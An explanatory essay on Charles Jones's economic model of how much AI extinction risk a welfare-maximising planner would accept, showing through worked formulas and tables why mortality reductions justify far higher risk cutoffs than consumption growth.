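# Why mortality gains rather than consumption gains drive economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

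## The question and the parts of the model

Some economists have begun to ask how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for the possible benefits of advanced AI. The best-known answer comes from a small model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford University. In the model, AI raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carries a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Under a common assumption about how fast extra consumption loses its value (γ = 2), the faster growth justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate from ordinary causes, the acceptable risk rises to 29.0 percent.

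Expert estimates of the danger fall between those two numbers. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Someone who put the risk at 7 percent and trusted the model would refuse an AI that only made people rich but accept one that also let them live twice as long.

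### Where the model comes from

Jones thinks of the puzzle as the Oppenheimer question. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he recounted how the physicists in the film worry before the first atomic test that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, then calculate that the chance is very small. Jones wanted to know how small is small enough, and whether the equations economists already use for business cycles and asset prices would give a sensible answer.

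Jones presented the model in May 2023 at Markus' Academy, an online lecture series run from Princeton. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates economics papers before peer review, issued it as a working paper that November, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in December 2024 as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*. He has since taken leave from Stanford to work as a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic from 30 June 2026, according to the author note in Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the summer 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

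The figures of 4.9 and 29.0 percent come from the November 2023 working paper, and they changed in later versions. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a summary for non-economists that borrows Jones's title, describes a later version in which the planner discounts the welfare of future generations at one rate and individuals discount their own later years at another. In that version, the acceptable risk is around 25 percent when AI halves the death rate. In his San Francisco talk, Jones gave an acceptable risk of 2 percent for growth alone at γ = 2 and 0.5 percent at γ = 3, compared with 25 percent when AI also halves mortality. Adding the mortality gain raises the acceptable risk at least as steeply in the later figures as in the earlier ones.

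Jones does not offer his analysis as advice on whether to stop AI. He wrote in the working paper that "the answer will surely depend on parameters that we cannot precisely quantify", and described his aim as bringing out the economic forces involved. He told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, for its article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. In San Francisco he called the model a toy model. In it, a planner, meaning an imagined decision-maker who maximises society's total welfare, either adopts the AI permanently or never does. Jones points out that real societies could spend money on making AI safer, or wait until the risk came down.

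### Marginal utility and γ

Economists use "utility" for the wellbeing a person gets from a given level of consumption, and "marginal utility" for the extra wellbeing from consuming a little more. Marginal utility falls as people get richer. In the example Jones gave SIEPR, an extra thousand dollars is very valuable to a poor person and less valuable to a rich person.

In the standard formula in macroeconomics, CRRA ("constant relative risk aversion") utility, the parameter γ sets how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. Marginal utility equals consumption raised to the power of minus γ, so when a person's consumption doubles, marginal utility drops to a half if γ is 1, to a quarter if γ is 2 and to an eighth if γ is 3. "Constant" means that γ is the same at every level of consumption, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year cuts marginal utility by the same factor as going from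 $2 million to $4 million.

The same number also describes a person's attitude to gambles, which is why its name refers to risk. One example is a coin toss that will either double or halve someone's consumption for life. With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, the person is indifferent between tossing the coin and keeping their current consumption. With γ = 2, the person would accept a certain loss of as much as 20 percent of consumption to avoid the toss. Most people can roughly gauge their own γ by considering how they feel about that bet, but its value for real populations is an empirical question, and the model's results depend heavily on it.

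### Why death is zero and life needs a constant

Economists usually compare one level of consumption with another. To evaluate a gamble on extinction, they have to compare being alive with being dead, which requires a term in the formula that they can usually ignore.

Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. He is free to do so, since only the difference in utility between being alive and being dead affects the result. But with death at zero, the CRRA formula on its own has the absurd implication that everyone alive is worse off than the dead whenever γ is above 1. The consumption part of utility is c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where c is consumption, and for these values of γ it is negative at every level of consumption. With γ = 2, it is −1/c. If c = 1 stands for average American consumption today, an average American gets −1, and someone who consumes ten times as much gets −0.1. A planner who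 added up welfare this way would prefer extinction.

So Jones adds a constant, written ū, to the utility of every living person in every year:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

(For γ = 1 the second term is the logarithm of c.) The constant is the same for rich and poor. It does not change marginal utility, so it does not affect how much people save or which jobs they take. Macroeconomists can usually ignore it because it matters only when lives are at stake.

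When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on utility. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, the value Jones uses, average consumption today gives a utility of 7 − 1 = 6. Doubling consumption gives 6.5, multiplying it by ten gives 6.9, and infinite consumption gives 7. Economists call such a utility function bounded. Log utility is unbounded because each doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69.

One difficulty with the constant arises at low consumption. The expression 7 − 1/c reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year on Jones's figure for that average. Below that level, the formula counts life as worse than death. Jones puts American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries, so the formula, read literally, implies that most people there would be better off dead, which nobody should accept. The constant is calibrated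 for the United States and does not carry over to other countries.

The other difficulty is that Jones holds the ceiling, ū, fixed. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's observation that a fixed ceiling may be wrong over long periods, because new products keep appearing. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. If new inventions raise ū, then an AI that invents things does more for people than move them closer to the existing limit, and the 4.9 percent is too low.

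### What a year of life is worth

Jones sets ū using the prices that governments put on safety. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. American agencies use numbers of about this size when they decide, for instance, how safe to make a highway.

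Jones values the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million and divides by the perhaps 40 years that person has left, which gives $250,000 per year. He puts annual consumption per person at around $40,000, so a year of life is worth a little over six times what an average person consumes in a year. Jones calls this ratio v and rounds it to 6.

It may seem odd that a year could be worth more than everything a person consumes during it. The reason is that the last dollar spent is the least valuable one. The first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, and the person would have paid far more for them than they cost. The formula for v captures this by dividing the whole utility of a year by the marginal utility of consumption, which converts it into money at the value of the last dollar, and then dividing by consumption:

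v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

At today's average, where c = 1, marginal utility is also 1, so v equals utility. Setting v = 6 then makes the constant ū equal to 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. All three curves therefore give the same value for a year of life to Americans now, but they differ in how much better that year could become.

The 6 is a rough figure. In the paper on safety spending, Jones kept the $10 million but used the 2023 level of consumption per person, $56,000, which makes an average American's remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over the same 40 years, that is 4.5 a year. Putting 4.5 into the formula of the 2023 working paper, with γ = 2, gives an acceptable risk of 6.25 percent for growth alone and about 30 percent with the halved death rate. Jones does not report these two percentages himself. An error of this size in v seems to change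 the acceptable risk noticeably for growth alone, but hardly at all with the halved death rate.

### Death rates and discounting

The death rate, m, is the share of people who die each year from ordinary causes such as cancer, heart disease or accidents, not from extinction. Jones assumes that m is the same at every age, so a 90-year-old is no more likely to die this year than a 20-year-old. This is not true of people, but it makes life expectancy easy to calculate. Rolling a six on a die takes six throws on average, because the chance on each throw is one in six. In the same way, a 1 percent chance of dying each year means a life expectancy of 100 years, and a 0.5 percent chance means 200.

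Discounting means giving future welfare less weight than present welfare. At a rate of 2 percent a year, a good life 35 years from now counts for about half as much as the same life today. The rate can include both impatience, which economists call time preference and write as ρ, and the chance that the world ends first. In Houlden's example, the world has a 1 percent risk of ending each year, so next year's welfare is worth 99 percent of this year's, just as if people discounted it by 1 percent.

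In Jones's model, the discount rate also depends on the birth rate b and the death rate m, because the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date. Births increase the weight of the future by making future populations larger, and deaths do the opposite, so the effective discount rate is ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent, and a death rate of 1 percent brings the total to 2 percent. An AI that cuts deaths therefore also gives the future more weight, which contributes substantially to the 29 percent figure.

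| | Without AI | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of consumption per year | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Death rate (m) | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Life expectancy | 100 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| Effective discount rate (ρ − b + m) | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Extinction-risk cutoff at γ = 2 | – | 4.9% | 29.0% |

### The extinction-risk cutoff

The last row of the table holds the quantity that Jones set out to find. The extinction-risk cutoff is the largest one-time probability of human extinction at which adopting the AI still raises expected welfare. Suppose a planner scores the future without AI at 95 and the future with AI, if humanity survives, at 100. Extinction scores nothing, since death has a utility of zero. A gamble with a 5 percent chance of extinction is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, the same as going without. At 4 percent the planner adopts the AI,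 and at 6 percent the planner leaves it alone. In general,

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

If AI doubled total welfare, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The planner would accept every risk short of certain death only if the improvement were infinite.

The formula can also be used to calculate the welfare gain from the cutoff. A cutoff of 4.9 percent means that total welfare in the fast-growing world is only about 5 percent higher than in the ordinary one, even though consumption there doubles roughly every seven years instead of every thirty-five. A cutoff of 29.0 percent means that welfare is about 41 percent higher.

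## Theory: why extra consumption justifies little extinction risk

The low cutoff for growth alone comes from the shape of the utility curve, which Jones first shows in a simple model. A planner can run an AI for any number of years, T. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once. Humanity either dies immediately or keeps the higher level of consumption forever, with no further growth.

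### When to switch the AI off

Suppose the planner has chosen some T and considers adding one more year. With probability δ, the extra year destroys the utility u(c) that each person gets from being alive, so the expected loss is δ × u(c). The extra year also raises consumption by a fraction g. Each extra unit is worth the marginal utility u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The loss and the gain are the same for every person in every future year, so population size and the discount rate don't affect the comparison.

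Dividing both sides by c × u′(c) turns the cost into δ × v(c), where v is the value of a year of life, and the gain into plain g. The planner therefore keeps the AI running until

v(c) = g / δ

Jones calls the right-hand side the AI benefit-cost ratio. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent extinction risk per year of use, the ratio is 10. Americans today value a year of life at 6 years of consumption (v = 6), so a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad for them as losing 6 percent of their consumption. A year of AI use raises their consumption by 10 percent, so the planner switches the AI on. But v rises as people get richer. Once it reaches 10, the loss from another year's risk equals the gain from growth, and the planner stops.

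How long this takes depends on γ. Under log utility, v equals 6 plus the logarithm of consumption, so doubling consumption only raises v from 6 to 6.7. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, which rises linearly with consumption, and the same doubling raises it to 13. With γ = 3, v rises with the square of consumption and reaches 25.5. It rises this fast when γ is 2 or 3 because marginal utility falls quickly. When people become twice as rich, their lives get slightly better, but they value their last dollar much less, so they would give up many more dollars to stay alive.

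| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

In Jones's model with g = 10 percent and δ = 1 percent, a planner with log utility runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2 and the same g and δ, the planner turns the AI off after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher.

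The 33 percent is the total risk at the best stopping point, which is different from the extinction-risk cutoff. If someone offered the log-utility planner the whole 55-fold rise in a single gamble, utility would go from 6 to 10, and the planner would accept a risk of up to 40 percent. With γ = 2, the same prize takes utility from 6 to 6.98, which justifies a risk of 14 percent. (Jones does not report these two figures, but they follow directly from his utility functions.)

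When γ is 2, faster growth from AI barely increases the extinction risk the planner will accept. Houlden considers an AI that delivers 30 percent growth at a 1 percent yearly risk, which the planner should run until a year of life is worth 30 years of consumption. By Jones's formula, a planner with log utility would run it for 80 years and accept a 55 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, tripling growth from 10 to 30 percent extends the run only from 4.5 years to 5.0, even though consumption rises much further in that time, to 4.4 times today's level.

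The yearly risk matters much more. If δ is 2 percent instead of 1, the benefit-cost ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ. Under log utility, the best policy jumps from 40 years of AI to none when the yearly risk rises from 1 percent to 2. Nobody can currently estimate the risk that precisely, and Jones describes both values as "completely made up". This is one of his reasons for turning to a second model, in which he solves for the largest acceptable risk instead of assuming a value for the actual risk.

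The stopping rule also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and would want the AI to run for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 percent, while someone who consumes twice the average would not want it to start. Jones concludes more generally that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, and rich or very risk-averse people less willing. People also differ in γ, and Jones worries about who will make the decision. He told SIEPR in an interview that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

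### Growth that would happen anyway

In this first model, consumption grows only while the AI is running. This overstates the AI's benefit, since the American economy has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years without it. When Houlden allowed for 2 percent growth in the years without AI and spread the risk over time, the optimal length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in the case closest to log utility. In another of his cases, the planner chose not to run the AI at all.

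Jones's second model, the one behind the 4.9 percent, includes ordinary growth from the start. For γ above 1, total welfare in this model works out as

U(g, m) = N₀ × [ ū / (ρ − b + m) + (c₀^(1−γ) / (1−γ)) × 1 / (ρ − b + m + (γ−1)g) ]

where N₀ is today's population and c₀ is today's consumption. The extinction-risk cutoff, which Jones writes as δ*, is one minus the ratio of U without AI to U with AI.

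With γ = 2, the utility of a year is a ceiling of 7 minus a shortfall of 1/c. In the welfare formula, the first term in the brackets is the value of living at that ceiling for ever, and the second, which is negative, accounts for the shortfall.

At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, a constant 7 a year for ever is worth 7 / 0.02 = 350. The shortfall starts at 1 and shrinks as people get richer. Without AI it shrinks by 2 percent a year, and discounting takes off another 2 percent, so the whole stream is worth 1 / 0.04 = 25. With AI it shrinks by 10 percent a year and is worth 1 / 0.12 = 8.33. Leaving out the size of the population, which cancels, this gives

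- welfare without AI: 350 − 25 = 325
- welfare with AI: 350 − 8.33 = 341.67
- cutoff: 1 − 325 / 341.67 = 4.9 percent

Ordinary growth already gives people 325 of a possible 350, or 93 percent of the most that any amount of consumption could give them. The AI removes two thirds of the small shortfall that remains. With γ = 3, ordinary growth gives people 97 percent of the maximum, and the cutoff is 1.9 percent.

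The effect is easier to see year by year. The table applies the same utility function to the two growth paths.

| Years from now | Consumption at 2% growth | Utility | Consumption at 10% growth | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.18 | 2.7 | 6.63 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.33 | 7.4 | 6.86 |
| 35 | 2.0 | 6.50 | 33 | 6.97 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 6.86 | 22,000 | 7.00 |

After a century, people in the fast-growing world consume about 3,000 times as much as people in the slow-growing one, but their lives are only 2 percent better. The gap in utility peaks at just over 0.5 after about 20 years, then narrows as the slow-growing world catches up, so the AI mostly brings forward improvements that were coming anyway. Extinction, by contrast, takes away all 6 or 7 units of utility in every year. Jones (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides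 for a Public Affairs Council meeting, that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV or a third iPhone. People who are already rich need more years to enjoy what they have.

At γ = 2, the first model allowed 4.5 years of AI, but with ordinary growth the planner would not run it for even one year. A single year of growth at 10 percent instead of 2 percent leaves consumption about 8 percent higher from then on, which cuts the shortfall of 25 by roughly 2. That is less than the expected loss of 3.25 from a 1 percent chance of losing 325.

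### Infinite consumption

In some economic models, machines that produce ideas drive growth to infinity in a finite time. Jones includes the most extreme version, a singularity that delivers infinite consumption on the day of adoption. With γ = 2, the shortfall vanishes at once and welfare rises to its maximum of 350. The cutoff for extinction risk is then 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent, and with γ = 3 it is 2.6 percent. In both cases, a planner who thought the risk was 10 percent would reject the singularity despite the infinite consumption.

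For this case the formula for the cutoff separates into two factors:

δ* = [ 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) ] × [ 1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀ / (ρ − b + m)) ]

Here g₀ is growth without AI, and v takes its present value of 6. The first factor is the share of maximum utility that people do not yet have. The second is the share of that gap, after discounting, that ordinary growth would leave open. At γ = 2, the first factor is 1/7, since people have 6/7 of the maximum, and the second is 1/2. Their product is 1/14, or 7.1 percent. At γ = 3, the factors are 1/13 and 1/3.

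This suggests that consumption could justify a large risk only if people valued their present lives less, expected slower growth without AI, or cared less about the future. The formula includes nothing about the AI because this case already assumes that the AI is as good for consumption as anything could be.

Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". This is a slight overstatement for γ = 2, where 10 percent growth provides two thirds of the welfare gain from infinite consumption. But the singularity adds only about two percentage points to the acceptable risk, so his remark is close enough for the decision about AI.

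If γ is 1 or below, the conclusion reverses, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Utility has no ceiling in this case, so even a tiny chance of infinite consumption outweighs everything humanity stands to lose. Jones writes that this "strikes me as unappealing" and notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on γ above 1 anyway. His reaction is understandable, but it is a judgement about the conclusion, not evidence about how people value consumption. Someone who found it equally absurd to refuse infinite wealth over a 3 percent risk could reject γ = 3 on the same grounds, so choosing between the values requires data on how people behave.

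A ceiling on utility is not enough by itself to make the planner cautious. In Jones's calculations with γ = 1.01, utility is bounded, but the cutoff for a singularity is still 93.4 percent. The ceiling in that case is 106, compared with a utility of 6 today, so life could become almost 18 times better. With γ = 2 it could become only a sixth better. The cutoff is low when the ceiling is close to Americans' current utility, as it is when γ is 2 or more and the value of life is high.

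*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of utility function to compare scenarios of AI growth and extinction, also warns about the role of γ. Economists normally use γ to describe how willing a person is to shift consumption between years. In these models, γ also determines how much risk humanity as a whole should take, and it is not obvious that it should. A person might be very averse to an uneven income without having a settled view on what chance of extinction would be tolerable. The paper treats this issue as largely unexplored and urges caution with its own results, which seems equally appropriate for Jones's.

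### How much growth to assume

Jones chose 10 percent growth as a generous assumption about AI. In his type of growth model, progress depends on the number of people looking for new ideas, so reaching 10 percent would require the research workforce to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. Jones thought this would be an amazing achievement, though some observers considered it possible.

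People in the AI industry now often predict as much or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

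The economists Moll and Imas disagree. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing very rapidly, but they think economic growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. Even this would be huge by historical standards, since an economy that grows at 4.7 percent a year doubles in 15 years. They argue that double-digit growth would require several things to go right together. For example, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what machines had made cheap, when they might prefer goods and services that still need human labour.

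The next table shows how the disagreement affects the growth-only cutoff. The figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 at 10 percent and infinite growth, and the 100 percent figure for log utility, are Jones's. The others come from his formula, or its equivalent for log utility, with only the growth rate changed.

| Growth with AI | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 17.6% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
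| 10% | 36.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 66.7% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Infinite | 100% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

Under log utility, the growth forecast determines whether the extinction risk is worth taking. With γ = 2, moving from Moll and Imas's forecast of 5 percent to Aschenbrenner's 30 percent raises the cutoff from 3.2 percent to 6.3 percent. That could change the mind of someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent, but not of someone who puts it at 10 percent. With γ = 3, neither person would change their mind under any growth forecast in the table.

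In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 and project growth that year of 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent, depending on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. They assign no probabilities to these scenarios. If each scenario's growth rate lasted forever, Jones's earlier formula would give cutoffs of 0.7, 3.4 and 5.6 percent at γ = 2. The team also surveyed almost 11,000 American adults about AI, and the median growth rate implied by the answers was 5.3 percent. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, the scenario in which they thought growth could increase greatly.

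The formula requires permanent growth, which none of these forecasts predicts. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. If an economy grows at 5 percent for 15 years and at 10 percent thereafter, the cutoff at γ = 2 is 3.8 percent. If it instead grows at 10 percent for 15 years and then returns permanently to 2 percent, the cutoff is 4.1 percent. A short boom that starts now is therefore worth slightly more than an endless one that starts in 15 years, because the first few doublings of consumption provide most of the welfare gain. Even a singularity would justify a risk of only about 4 percent if it arrived after 15 more years of ordinary growth.

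In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones now argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that people still have to do, because production depends on these weakest links. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might do little for growth, but it could help someone hack a virology lab. A planner who faces the risk now and gets the growth later should accept less risk than the 4.9 percent suggests.

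Moll and Imas point out that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits, in which case living standards would rise more than the growth rate indicates. But the gains could also be worth less than Jones's model implies, because it assumes that everyone consumes the same amount. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, but total labour income barely changes and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. With γ = 2, an extra dollar does 25 times as much for a person with average consumption as for a person who consumes five times the average. If the gains went mostly to rich people, they would not justify even a 4.9 percent risk of extinction. Redistribution could prevent this. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9 percent of GDP would fully compensate workers in the occupations that lose out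 and still leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent ahead, though no country has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

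## Theory: why lower death rates justify much more

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year would probably improve medicine too. Researchers already use AI to work out how proteins fold, look for drugs and read medical images, and Jones thinks a system that sped up innovation so much "would surely create innovations that also reduce mortality". He therefore also assumes that the AI in his model halves the death rate, to 0.5 percent a year.

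With γ = 2, the calculation again starts with the value of living at the ceiling of 7 for ever and subtracts the shortfall. The lower death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, so a constant 7 a year is now worth 7 / 0.015 = 466.67, up from 350. The shortfall shrinks by 10 percent a year as people get richer, and discounting takes off another 1.5 percent, which makes it worth 1 / 0.115 = 8.70. The result is

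- welfare without AI: 325
- welfare with AI: 466.67 − 8.70 = 457.97
- cutoff: 1 − 325 / 457.97 = 29.0 percent

Fast growth alone raises welfare by about 17, to 341.67. Halving the death rate as well adds 116, about seven times as much.

### Separating the two gains

Jones reports the lower death rate only in combination with 10 percent growth or a singularity, but his formula also gives its value alone. If AI halves the death rate and growth stays at 2 percent, the shortfall is worth 1 / 0.035 = 28.57 and welfare comes to 438.10. The cutoff from lower mortality alone is then 25.8 percent. Also raising growth from 2 to 10 percent adds only 3.2 percentage points to the cutoff.

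The next table splits each welfare total into two factors, the number of discounted years and the average utility of a year. The number of discounted years is the sum of all future years per person alive today, with later years counting for less. It is 1 / 0.02 = 50 at an effective discount rate of 2 percent, and 66.7 at 1.5 percent. Dividing welfare by this number gives the average utility of a year.

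| What AI changes (γ = 2) | Discounted years | Average utility of a year | Welfare | Extinction-risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 6.50 | 325 | – |
| Growth rises to 10% | 50 | 6.83 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Death rate halves | 66.7 | 6.57 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Both | 66.7 | 6.87 | 458.0 | 29.0% |

Faster growth makes the average year 5 percent better, while the lower death rate provides a third more years. The lower death rate also makes the average year slightly better, because more people survive into the richer future that ordinary growth brings, which is why average utility in the third row is 6.57 rather than 6.50.

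The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, reached the same conclusion from Jones's published table. Going from 10 percent growth to infinite growth barely changes the acceptable risk, while doubling the lifespan raises it about tenfold. The increase is sixfold at γ = 2 and fourteenfold at γ = 3, where the acceptable risk rises from 1.9 to 26.5 percent.

### Better years and more years

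At γ = 2, higher consumption can improve an average American's year by at most a sixth. But someone who lives through a year in which they would otherwise have died gains the year's entire utility, which is 6 or 7 units.

The two benefits also develop differently over time. After 20 years, life in the fast-growing world is 8 percent better than in the ordinary one. If AI had halved the death rate instead, the population would by then be about 10 percent larger than without AI, so the two benefits start out similar. But after 100 years, the benefit from growth has fallen to 2 percent, while the population with the lower death rate is 65 percent larger and the gap is still widening. Without discounting, this gain would be infinite.

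In Jones's model, a lower death rate leads to a larger population. Some of the increase comes from extra births, because Jones keeps the birth rate per person fixed and people who survive go on having children. But the high cutoff for acceptable extinction risk doesn't depend on these extra births. Jones shows this with a simpler case, in which the number of births per year never changes and everyone lives for a fixed number of years. If a million people are born every year and each lives to 100, there are always 100 million people alive. If each lives to 200, there are 200 million. Without discounting, total welfare doubles, and the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent. This result requires a planner who counts a life of 200 years as twice as good as a life of 100.

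### The limit in which consumption gains count for nothing

The role of mortality is clearest if consumption drops out altogether. Suppose that people are already so close to the ceiling that every year has the same utility u, with or without AI. Welfare is then just the size of the population times u, divided by the effective discount rate:

U = N₀ × u / (ρ − b + m)

When this goes into the formula for the cutoff, N₀ and u cancel, which leaves

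cutoff = 1 − (ρ − b + m_AI) / (ρ − b + m₀) = (m₀ − m_AI) / (ρ − b + m₀)

where m₀ is the death rate without AI and m_AI the death rate with it. In Jones's example this is 0.5 / 2, or 25 percent.

This formula does not include the growth rate, the value of a year of life, or γ. That is why lowering v from 6 to 4.5 hardly changes the cutoff when AI halves the death rate, and why Jones's figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close together. Even under log utility, which has no ceiling, the log version of his formula gives a cutoff of 28.4 percent when AI halves the death rate without adding any growth.

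Jones's formula for a singularity that also reduces mortality contains this limit as one of its parts. Rearranged, it becomes

δ* = (m₀ − m_AI) / (ρ − b + m₀) + [ 1 / (1 + (γ−1)v) ] × [ (ρ − b + m_AI) / (ρ − b + m₀ + (γ−1)g₀) ]

The first term is the mortality gain, and the second is what infinite consumption adds. With γ = 2 and a halved death rate, the mortality term is 25 percent and the consumption term is 1/7 × 1.5/4, or 5.4 percent. They sum to 30.4 percent, the cutoff Jones reports for this case. With γ = 3, the mortality term is still 25 percent, and the consumption term falls to 1.9 percent.

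The limiting formula depends on the discount rate. Doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of 25 percent rather than 50 percent because the planner discounts the future by 1 percent a year for reasons other than death (ρ − b = 1 percent). If that rate were 3 percent, the same medical progress would justify a risk of only 12.5 percent. Disputing the 25 percent figure therefore requires arguing about how much future years count, since better evidence on γ would hardly change it.

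In the later version of the model, the 1 percent is the rate at which each person discounts their own later years. Houlden works through the case in which a singularity occurs and these people's life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, and again gets 25 percent. The arithmetic is the same because a person who discounts at 1 percent and dies at a rate of 1 percent values their remaining life at 50 years, and at 66.7 years if the death rate halves. So the 25 percent can be read as one person's attitude to their own survival, without having to value a larger population.

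### "In the same units"

Jones's own explanation is that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as existential risk. He illustrates it with the simpler of his two models, in which AI carries an extinction risk of δ in each year of use. A person then stays alive for T years with probability

S(T) = exp[−(δ + m) × T]

Only the sum of δ and m matters. Without AI, a person with a 1 percent yearly death rate has a 61 percent chance of being alive in 50 years. If AI cuts the ordinary death rate to 0.5 percent but adds a 0.5 percent yearly risk of extinction, the chance is still 61 percent. A person who cares only about their own survival and consumption is therefore better off with AI if it raises their consumption at all.

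*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives the same sum for society as a whole. In its measure of total welfare, the discount rate is the individual death rate plus the yearly extinction risk, minus the birth rate.

Houlden shows how this changes the rule for switching the AI off. Suppose that each year of AI use raises the population by a fraction n, perhaps through better medicine. The planner should then keep the AI running until

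v(c) = g / (δ − n)

The population gain is subtracted directly from the extinction risk. With 10 percent growth and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the planner would never switch the AI on without a population gain. If the AI also adds 1 percent to the population in each year of use, the net risk is 1 percent, and a planner with γ = 2 runs it for four and a half years, accepting a total extinction risk of about 9 percent. If the population gain n is as large as the extinction risk δ, the planner has no reason ever to stop, because a life saved offsets a life lost however rich people are. Consumption growth can never have this effect when v, the value of a year of life, rises without limit, because v eventually exceeds any fixed ratio of growth to risk.

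At the San Francisco Fed, Jones said, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." He said people always choose lives over consumption, but a cure for cancer would put lives on both sides of the decision. He had thought he might accept an extinction risk of half a percent, and was surprised that his own preferences seemed to imply 25 percent. He added that the argument works for everyone at once only if everyone is identical.

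In his August 2025 slides on AI safety spending, Jones shortens the argument further, writing that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I." and that only the total risk matters. This is correct when people face both risks every year, as in the formula for S(T). But the 25 percent comes from his other model, in which the whole extinction risk arrives on the first day and the medical benefit arrives over centuries. The next table uses his death rates to compare a person's chances of being alive in the two cases.

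| Years from now | Alive without AI | Alive with AI, after a 25% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% |
| 20 | 82% | 68% |
| 58 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 37% | 45% |
| 200 | 14% | 28% |

For the first 58 years, which is longer than most people plan for, the person who takes the gamble is less likely to be alive than the person who refuses it. A person who discounts later years by 1 percent a year is indifferent to this gamble. A person who gives every year the same weight should accept a risk of up to 50 percent, while someone who cares only about the next 50 years, and weights those equally, should accept no more than 11 percent. The value of γ is irrelevant to the comparison because the gain and the risk are in the same units, but the highest acceptable risk also depends on how a person weighs an early death against a very long life.

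Jones notes another limit to the argument. His planner treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He accepts that many people would consider extinction worse, which could lower the cutoffs.

### An exchange rate between growth and survival

Both benefits enter the same welfare formula, so they can be compared. With γ = 2, lowering the death rate from 1 percent to 0.906 percent, without the extra growth, would give a planner the same welfare as 10 percent growth. In the model, that lower death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 110.

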